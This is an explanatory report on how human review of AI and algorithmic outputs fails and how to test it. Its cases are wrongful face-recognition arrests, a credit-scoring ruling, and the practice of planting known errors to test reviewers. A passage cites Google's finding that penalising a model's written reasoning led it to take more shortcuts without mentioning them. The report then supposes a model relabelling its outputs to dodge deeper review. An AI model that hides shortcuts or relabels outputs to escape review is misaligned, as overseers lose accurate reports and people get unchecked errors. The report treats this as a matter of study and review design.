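Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a cheque that someone else had presented at a bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank at the time. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

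Osorio alleges that the detective relied on face recognition alone. He also alleges that department policy treats face matches only as leads, not as identifications. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law.

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. A judge at this stage asks whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the detective did or what the policy requires. But Meredith did write that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects US officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. His reasoning doesn't seem to depend on the department calling its matches leads, so an arrest on a face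 match alone would be just as unlawful in a department that didn't use that label.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer wouldn't have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. The judge who signs a warrant is also a reviewer, but usually sees only what the police put in the application.

### A "93% match" in Florida

Much more detail is public about the arrest of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. The ACLU's press release *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial* (2026) announced his lawsuit on 10 June 2026. The original complaint, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a face database. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 13 July, leaves him out. The account below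 comes from the amended complaint, so it consists of allegations. Some quote police notes and the warrant application, which are easy to verify. Others are made "upon information and belief", meaning that Dillon's lawyers think they are true but don't have direct proof.

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. In the photos, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned to one side. Dillon's lawyers believe these photos were later used in the face search. The restaurant's manager told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer.

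The officer sent the pictures to nearby agencies, and on 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied. According to the officer's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, over 300 miles away, that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls the officer replying that he was convinced it was Dillon.

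In January, the manager picked Dillon's photo out of six and wrote that she was completely sure. Two days later, a search of licence plate cameras found neither of his vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024 the officer requested a warrant, a judge signed it the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. The complaint gives the figure as 69 days, which doesn't match its own dates.

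| Date | What happened | What the claim had become |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 December 2023 | Software returned a list of possible matches | Shortlist |
| 15 December 2023 | The sergeant reported a "93% match" to one man | Definite identification |
| 10 January 2024 | The manager picked the same man from six photos | Apparently two identifications |
| 31 July 2024 | The officer requested a warrant and cited both | A case for arrest |
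| 26 August 2024 | A deputy arrested Dillon | An arrest |

The claim grew stronger at every step, while the evidence for it barely changed. The biggest jump came first, in an email. A similarity score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance of being right, as "Hard cases" explains. Dillon's lawyers also believe the sergeant didn't mention how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored.

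They also allege that the warrant application left out the phone call, the plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the distance to Fort Myers. The negative plate search is fairly weak evidence that Dillon wasn't there, since cameras don't cover every road and a man can travel in someone else's car. The manager's remark is much harder to explain away, because to be a regular at that McDonald's, Dillon would have had to keep making a 600-mile round trip. Someone new to the case who read the whole file could have noticed this in minutes, but Dillon's lawyers allege that no supervisor reviewed the face match, the lineup or the application.

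### Why the lineup added so little

The warrant application presented the manager's choice alongside the face match, as if two separate methods had found the same man. But the software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage. Dillon's lawyers argue that the other five photos showed people who resembled Dillon and therefore looked less like the culprit than he did. A witness who remembered the culprit well would then tend to pick Dillon's photo.

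The million-face example from "Checking a definite identification" shows how much this matters. There, 100 searches produced 45 right matches and 100 wrong ones, so 31% of matches were right. Suppose police put every matched person in a lineup, and witnesses pick the right person 60% of the time, or 27 times out of 45. If the 100 wrong people looked no more like the culprit than the other people in their lineups, witnesses might pick five of them, and 84% of the picks would be right. If witnesses pick 40 of them because they are lookalikes, only 40% of the picks are right. The lineup has then raised the figure from 31% to 40%, although everyone involved probably thinks it has settled the matter. (The pick rates are invented.)

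Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US that followed a false face match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photos. These cases show that a witness's agreement is a poor safeguard against a false match. They don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the arrests in which the match and the witness were both right, and some wrongful arrests will never become public.

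Courts may still give a lineup some weight. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after a false match and a lineup in which the witness chose her photo. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge called her arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer. The case may differ from Osorio's in other ways, but a police force can't count on lawsuits to enforce its policy on leads.

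### A label without a procedure

The Jacksonville Beach police department's written order correctly labels results from the state's main face database "strictly investigative leads", and it requires officers to base any action on the department's own decision about who someone is. But Dillon's lawyers allege that the order contains no instructions for making that decision. Without them, an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough, and the lawyers argue that this happened.

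A label like this also makes it easy for each person to assume someone else will do the real checking. After the charges were dropped, the department said only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to pursue a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face match as grounds for arrest, and the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said results are never "matches". Yet a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office had reported a match, with a percentage.

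The people involved also knew different things. The sergeant could see the candidate list and the quality of the image, and the investigating officer knew about the regular customer and the scar. If Dillon's lawyers are right about the email, nobody had all of this information.

More training might not have helped. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer in Reno, Nevada, agreed under oath that an arrest based on face recognition needs corroboration and that he had none. He said this in January 2026, well after the arrest, so he may have learned the rule late. But if he knew it at the time, another reminder that matches are only leads would not have made a difference.

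### An app whose matches count as final

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government records. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described ICE's policy for the app in a statement that the news site 404 Media published in October 2025. He said ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer may then ignore evidence of US citizenship, even a birth certificate. His account is secondhand, and ICE's written instructions would be better evidence.

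If Thompson is right, a wrong match can do harm without anyone at ICE breaking a rule. Officers allegedly ignored the Florida and Kentucky policies, which treated a match as only a lead, but ICE's policy would let officers treat it as a finding. Under this report's scheme, an output that settles a person's status should get the deepest review. That output makes two claims, that the app matched the right person and that the person's record is up to date, and either could be wrong. Suppose officers scan 900 citizens and the app links 1% of them to a non-citizen's record. A birth certificate may be the quickest way for those nine people to expose the error, but the policy would let officers disregard it.

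### When a score is the decision

The EU's highest court has dealt with a similar problem in consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

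EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

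The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain anything, and the lender usually couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Dillon's lawyers describe a similar problem, in which the person who understood the search worked in a different office from the person who relied on it.

Although this law doesn't govern police investigations and has no force in Florida, the reasoning applies to any review scheme. The depth of review should depend on the strongest use that anyone makes of an output, whatever its producer calls it. A head CT score that determines which patients wait until morning, as under "Hard cases", needs the same review as a decision, even if it is labeled "for information only".

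The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so an organization has to find its own measure. That measure needs more than a count of how often people follow the output. A bank that refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores might be relying on the score, or it might have refused them anyway because of their income and payment history. The bank's decisions on low-scoring applicants with otherwise good records are more informative. If it refuses 95 of 100 such applicants, the score is determining its decisions, but if it refuses 20, the score is one consideration among several.

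An obvious objection to this principle is that nobody knows an output's eventual use when it first arrives. The sergeant couldn't have known in December that his email would lead to an arrest in August. Reviewing every lead as if it might end in an arrest would be safe but far too expensive. The alternative is to keep the early review light and add another whenever somebody wants to do more with the claim. In the worked example from "How much review a claim is worth", a quick check was the best choice for a shortlist, but an organization that gives an identification the same quick check instead of an independent review loses $1,155 of net benefit each time.

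### Labels that are wrong from the start

So far, the labels were accurate when people first applied them. Sometimes the label is wrong before anyone receives the output.

Vendors have reasons to choose a modest label, as the EU's exemption for preparatory tools and the FDA's old rule on lists showed. If SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information had succeeded, its scores would have stayed outside the rules on automated decisions. A modest label can also move responsibility to the customer. Dillon's lawyers allege that the training materials for FACES, the Pinellas database, leave users to decide whether there is a match but give them no procedure for deciding. This doesn't prove that vendors mislabel outputs on purpose. A buyer can largely avoid the question of intent by asking for a sample of real outputs and a record of what other customers did with them.

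AI models can make the opposite mistake and present a guess as an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models answer factual questions wrongly when they could have admitted they didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In October, the firm found a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

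A reviewer needs to know what share of a model's answers are wrong, which these rates don't measure. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000. The first guesses on 59% of the other 400, which adds 236 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on 4% and adds 16, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. The two models' answers could be worded alike, and an organization that sorts outputs by wording would then give both the same review, although the first model's answers are wrong about ten times as often. Rates for scans or legal documents may be different, so each organization has to measure its own.

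Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about training the model to label its outputs more carefully. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, which changed the model's writing much more than its behavior. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

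Google's report isn't about review labels, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a company trains a model to keep review costs down, and its policy sends every "identified" person to a second examiner but gives a "possible match" only a quick look. The model could reduce costs by labeling the same names "possible match". Reviewers would spend less time, but detectives would get the same names with the same error rate. It is safer to have ordinary software or the person receiving the output assign the label, using features the model can't change by rewording. These include the number of names and, probably better, the step somebody wants to take next.

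### Reviewing again when the use changes

A fresh review should happen before anyone puts a claim to a stronger use. Ideally the reviewer is someone other than the person who wants to use it:

| Earlier use | Stronger use | Fresh review |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlist from a face search | One name goes to a detective | A second examiner compares the image with several candidates, without knowing which one the first examiner chose |
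| A name to look into | A warrant request | Someone outside the case reads the whole file, including the evidence against a match |
| A "possible nodule" on a scan | A booking for surgery | A second radiologist reads the scan without the AI's marks |
| A credit score as background | Refusal of a loan | A loan officer assesses the application before seeing the score |

This takes less time than it might seem because most leads are dropped. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches a month, pursues a name in 100 cases and requests a warrant in ten. A two-minute look at every list takes about 33 hours, a 20-minute review of each name takes another 33, and an hour on each warrant file takes ten. The total is about 77 hours. A 20-minute review of every search would take 333 hours and would miss the evidence detectives gather later.

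The review has to be hard to skip. Software keeps AI agents within their permissions by blocking forbidden calls, and a police force can do something similar with paperwork. If a warrant form won't go through until a named reviewer has signed off the file, an officer who forgets that a match is only a lead still can't get a warrant without that review.

Serious uses should require **outside evidence**. A reviewer can test a piece of evidence by asking whether it would probably have looked the same if the software had picked an innocent lookalike. A lineup fails this test, as does a second opinion on the same photo, including the one that Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires. Phone location data passes, because an innocent lookalike would rarely have been at the scene. Dillon's lawyers believe that the man in the McDonald's had ordered online, which would have left a phone number, email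 address or payment method, and that the police never asked for the records. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana already prohibit arrests based only on a face match and a photo lineup. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

This requirement will let some guilty people go. In the million-face example, suppose police find outside evidence against 36 of the 45 right matches, and misleading evidence against five of the 100 wrong ones. They miss nine culprits, at least for now, but 88% of the people they could arrest are the right ones, compared with 31% of the original matches. The file should also record every check that counted against the match, or the reviewer will see only the evidence the detective chose to keep.

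The original output should stay attached to the file at every step. For a face search, that means the image as submitted, the complete candidate list with scores, the software's name and settings, and the name of whoever chose the candidate. A later reviewer can then see that a "93% match" was one face among many. Defendants need this record too. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives used a poor photo to search for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to Dillon's lawyers, the software had low confidence in its results, but an analyst still sent officers the photo and criminal history of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false but couldn't get enough information before his trial to challenge it.

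Keeping the list harms the other people on it, since a file with 20 candidates ties at least 19 innocent people to a crime. A police force can reduce the harm by replacing their names with numbers and letting only the reviewers, the judge and the defence see the list. It should also delete the other faces once the case and any appeals are over, so that nobody later finds one of them in an old file and treats it as a new lead.

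## Testing whether the reviews catch errors

A fresh review at each step protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors, and plenty of evidence shows that reviewers often don't. If they miss most errors at every depth of review, choosing which outputs get a deeper review makes little difference.

### The case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and similar texts. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some let a person overrule the machine, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that none of these gives reliable protection. Having a person approve everything satisfies the first kind. People who use their judgement often reject good advice and accept bad advice. In one study Green cites, London police judged matches from live facial recognition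 to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training.

Green's second criticism is that oversight can make things worse. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's in-house privacy watchdog, has similar concerns. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions in three groups:

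- About the technology: that systems will stay within the conditions their designers expected, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and machines together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that reviewers have the authority to disagree, that they have the means to override the system, that people and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a bad system.
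- About the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

Reviewers can let errors through for reasons that have little to do with attention. In Poland, software sorted job seekers into three categories, and employment advisers were allowed to change the result. But some local managers discouraged or banned changes, so an adviser could spot an error and still let it through. A test of reviewers should therefore count the errors they stop rather than the errors they notice.

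Results vary too much to support a general verdict on human review. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but fingerprint verifiers in Miami caught all 17 false identifications they received. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Biro and colleagues got a much worse result in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, which suggests a catch rate of about 25% to 35%.

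An organization therefore can't assume that its reviewers are good or bad, but it can test them. Green still sees a place for human oversight, and proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of it works, and get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to slip wrong outputs in among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done this for years with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets feedback on whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if they catch too few of these images.

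*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of planted items on average. The rate for real threats could be lower, because some of the planted images were recognizable as fakes. Screeners who rated 600 of the images found that 34% looked wrong or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items added to a tray of loose belongings and 8% for items added to a bag.

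People who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, a problem crime laboratories also face when they test their staff. In a 2014 survey of 409 public laboratories in the US, 97% used some form of proficiency test, but only 10% used blind tests, in which analysts don't know they are being tested (Neuman, Hong and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories*).

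The Houston Forensic Science Center began submitting fake cases to its analysts in 2015, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A separate quality team invents a suspect, prepares the evidence and sends it through the police property room. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases and recognized 51 as tests. Some tests had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the team started writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. Analysts who spot a test get a coffee-shop gift card, and those who guess wrong pay $1. This system helps the team find out what gave the test away.

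The laboratory aims for fake cases to make up about 5% of its work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Planting errors in AI outputs should be cheaper, since it doesn't require firing guns or buying blood samples. The best source of errors to plant is the system's own past mistakes, which look exactly like its real outputs.

Omissions are harder to plant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Of these attempts, 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

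The organization also has to stop planted errors from causing harm. Houston keeps its fake DNA profiles out of the national database. A police force that plants a wrong name in its face search results needs software that withdraws the name as soon as the reviewer has decided, before a detective can see it.

### What 42 out of 60 shows

Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%. Luck affects the result, so the true catch rate could be higher or lower. The usual formula for a 95% range is:

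> 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.70 ± 0.12

The range is therefore roughly 58% to 82%. Halving its width would take four times as many planted errors.

The 70% could also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 60 errors were of three kinds:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 20 | 19 | 95% | 75–100% |
| Bad recommendation | 20 | 16 | 80% | 56–94% |
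| False "nothing found" | 20 | 7 | 35% | 15–59% |
| All | 60 | 42 | 70% | 58–82% |

The first three ranges use an exact method because the simple formula is unreliable for small samples. Reviewers miss most of the false "nothing found" results, and even the top of the range for those results is below the bottom of the range for wrong names. With only 20 errors of each kind, the test can detect a gap this large, but not one between 80% and 70%.

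Examiners in Houston's firearms section judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false identifications or false exclusions in 51 fake cases, but 40% of the comparisons ended as "inconclusive". The rate was 31% for pairs from the same gun and 74% for pairs from different guns. For pairs from the same gun, examiners were undecided on 57% of bullets but only 5% of cartridge cases. The laboratory made some comparisons hard on purpose and accepts "inconclusive" as a correct answer if the marks are poor. Even so, someone who saw only "no errors" wouldn't know that examiners rarely managed to rule a gun out.

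AI reviewers need separate tests too. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and checked whether they scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve half the time. Across eight designs, the reviewers succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. They did better if they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so results for one kind of reviewer may not apply to the other.

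### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things they seldom see. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search X-ray images find a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At 2%, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that it contains no target.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because if each student is usually wrong, the wrong answer will usually win the vote. Adding reviewers may therefore do little to catch rare errors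 if all the reviewers see the same mix of cases.

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The app mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they got those right. When the share of these known images that showed a cancerous cell rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

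Planting errors measures how well people review, but it also changes how they review. An organization that plants errors for a month and then stops can't assume the catch rate will stay the same. It also has to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, or it could mistake general suspicion for skill at finding errors.

Better AI models make errors rarer, so this problem is likely to grow. Naito notes that checking can therefore become more expensive, citing work by Bastani and Cachon showing that it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as AI gets more accurate. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because reviewers see so few errors. Per 1,000 outputs, the errors that get through fall from 15 to 6. The new model is still safer, but reviewers catch only 4 errors instead of 35 for the same amount of work. If the organization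 also triples its use of the model, 18 errors get through instead of the original 15.

### Sampling the outputs nobody reviews

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes, but not how often the AI makes them. To estimate that rate for outputs that skip review, the organization has to check a random sample of them, as laboratories do when they re-examine 10% of negative smears.

If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 300 random ones are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 random outputs, the organization can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 outputs without an error. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the error rate. If the reviewer finds one error, the organization needs about 475 outputs instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

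This assumes that the person checking the sample catches every error. If they catch only 70%, the organization needs about 430 clean outputs instead of 300. The organization can measure the checker's catch rate by planting errors in the sample.

A sample with no errors can also be weak evidence about small groups. If 5% of the outputs concern patients with a rare condition, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. If all 15 are correct, that shows only that the error rate for these patients is below about 18%. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups and more checking where the risk is high. It also points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect, so sampling alone isn't enough for actions that can't be undone.

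### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Many schemes send an output to a person only if the software's confidence score is low. Reviewers might then catch every error in the outputs they check while most errors never reach them.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics under eight plausible set-ups, such as with or without worked examples in the instructions. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent any output with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, or about 11 to 490 questions, depending on the set-up.

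In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule flagged only 0.9% and accuracy barely changed. The software sometimes read the score from a point before the model had given its answer, which may explain this result. Yorke's study didn't include any reviewers, but an organization could easily misread the score in the same way without noticing, because overall accuracy would look normal.

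Another common approach is to run the AI several times and review only the outputs where the runs disagree. In Yorke's test, the eight set-ups disagreed on 291 questions. They agreed on the other 908, but on 191 of those their shared label differed from the human coders' label. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, but a reviewer who saw only the disputed questions wouldn't have seen any of the 191.

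The choice of system can also affect the reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A few hundred past cases with known answers are worth keeping. After any change to the model, instructions or settings, staff can rerun them and count how many of the wrong outputs reach a reviewer.

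### Warning signs

Routine records can show that something may be wrong between tests:

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The outputs are nearly all right | Reviewers click "yes" without looking | Plant errors |
| Reviews are very short | The cases are easy | Reviewers don't open the evidence | Compare catch rates for fast and slow reviews |
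| Two reviewers never disagree | The answers are obvious | The second copies the first | Hide the first conclusion in some cases |
| More outputs fall into lightly reviewed kinds | The cases have changed | Staff or software relabel outputs to avoid review | Sample the growing kind and rerun old cases |

An approval rate can't establish how well reviewers catch errors unless the system's error rate is also known. The EDPS cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If officers rejected only wrong recommendations, the system could have been wrong 7% of the time, with officers catching about 70% of the errors, or wrong 25% of the time, with officers catching 20% of them. Approval fatigue, described in "Approving an action by an AI agent", would produce the same approval rate.

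Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement between reviewers and the system as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. Green warns against responding with more overrides, because people often override correct outputs. A target for rejections would probably just make reviewers reject more of them.

Review time can also be a poor measure of whether reviews catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

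It helps to know how often reviewers normally disagree with the first examiner. In Houston's firearms section, eight of 40 blind verifications led to a different conclusion from the first examiner's. At that rate, the chance of 20 blind reviews in a row without a disagreement is about 1%. Easier work should produce fewer disagreements, so each organization needs its own figure.

### Moving a kind of claim up or down

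The measured rates can replace the guesses in the rule from "How much review a claim is worth". In the worked example there, an independent review caught 70% of errors and was worth its extra cost over a quick check if the expected loss was above $112.50 per output. If tests show that it catches only 45%, that threshold rises to $300.

A kind of claim should be reviewed one level more deeply if samples show that errors have become common enough to justify the extra cost, or if people have started using the output for a more serious decision. A single serious error that got through review is a good reason to make this change temporarily while someone investigates, because waiting for statistical certainty would expose more people to the same error, while a few weeks of unnecessary review would only cost money.

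A deeper review won't help if it misses the same errors. For a "nothing found" result, a new search may be better than having a second person check the same empty results. If no practical check catches enough errors, the organization should stop using the output for that decision. Green recommends the same for algorithms that people trust only with frequent overrides.

Moving to a lighter review needs stronger evidence. Suppose an error costs $2,000 and the organization wants to replace the $5 quick check with spot checks. The quick check pays for itself if more than about 0.8% of outputs are wrong, so before switching, the organization needs to find no errors in a sample of about 360 outputs, or about 510 if the person checking them catches only 70% of errors. It should keep sampling after the switch in case the error rate rises again.

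A new model version or a change of settings makes the old sample much less useful, so the organization should return the claim to its earlier depth of review until it has checked a new sample. Checking 510 outputs at five minutes each takes about 43 hours. If the vendor updates the model every month, keeping the quick check may take less time than checking a new sample after each update.
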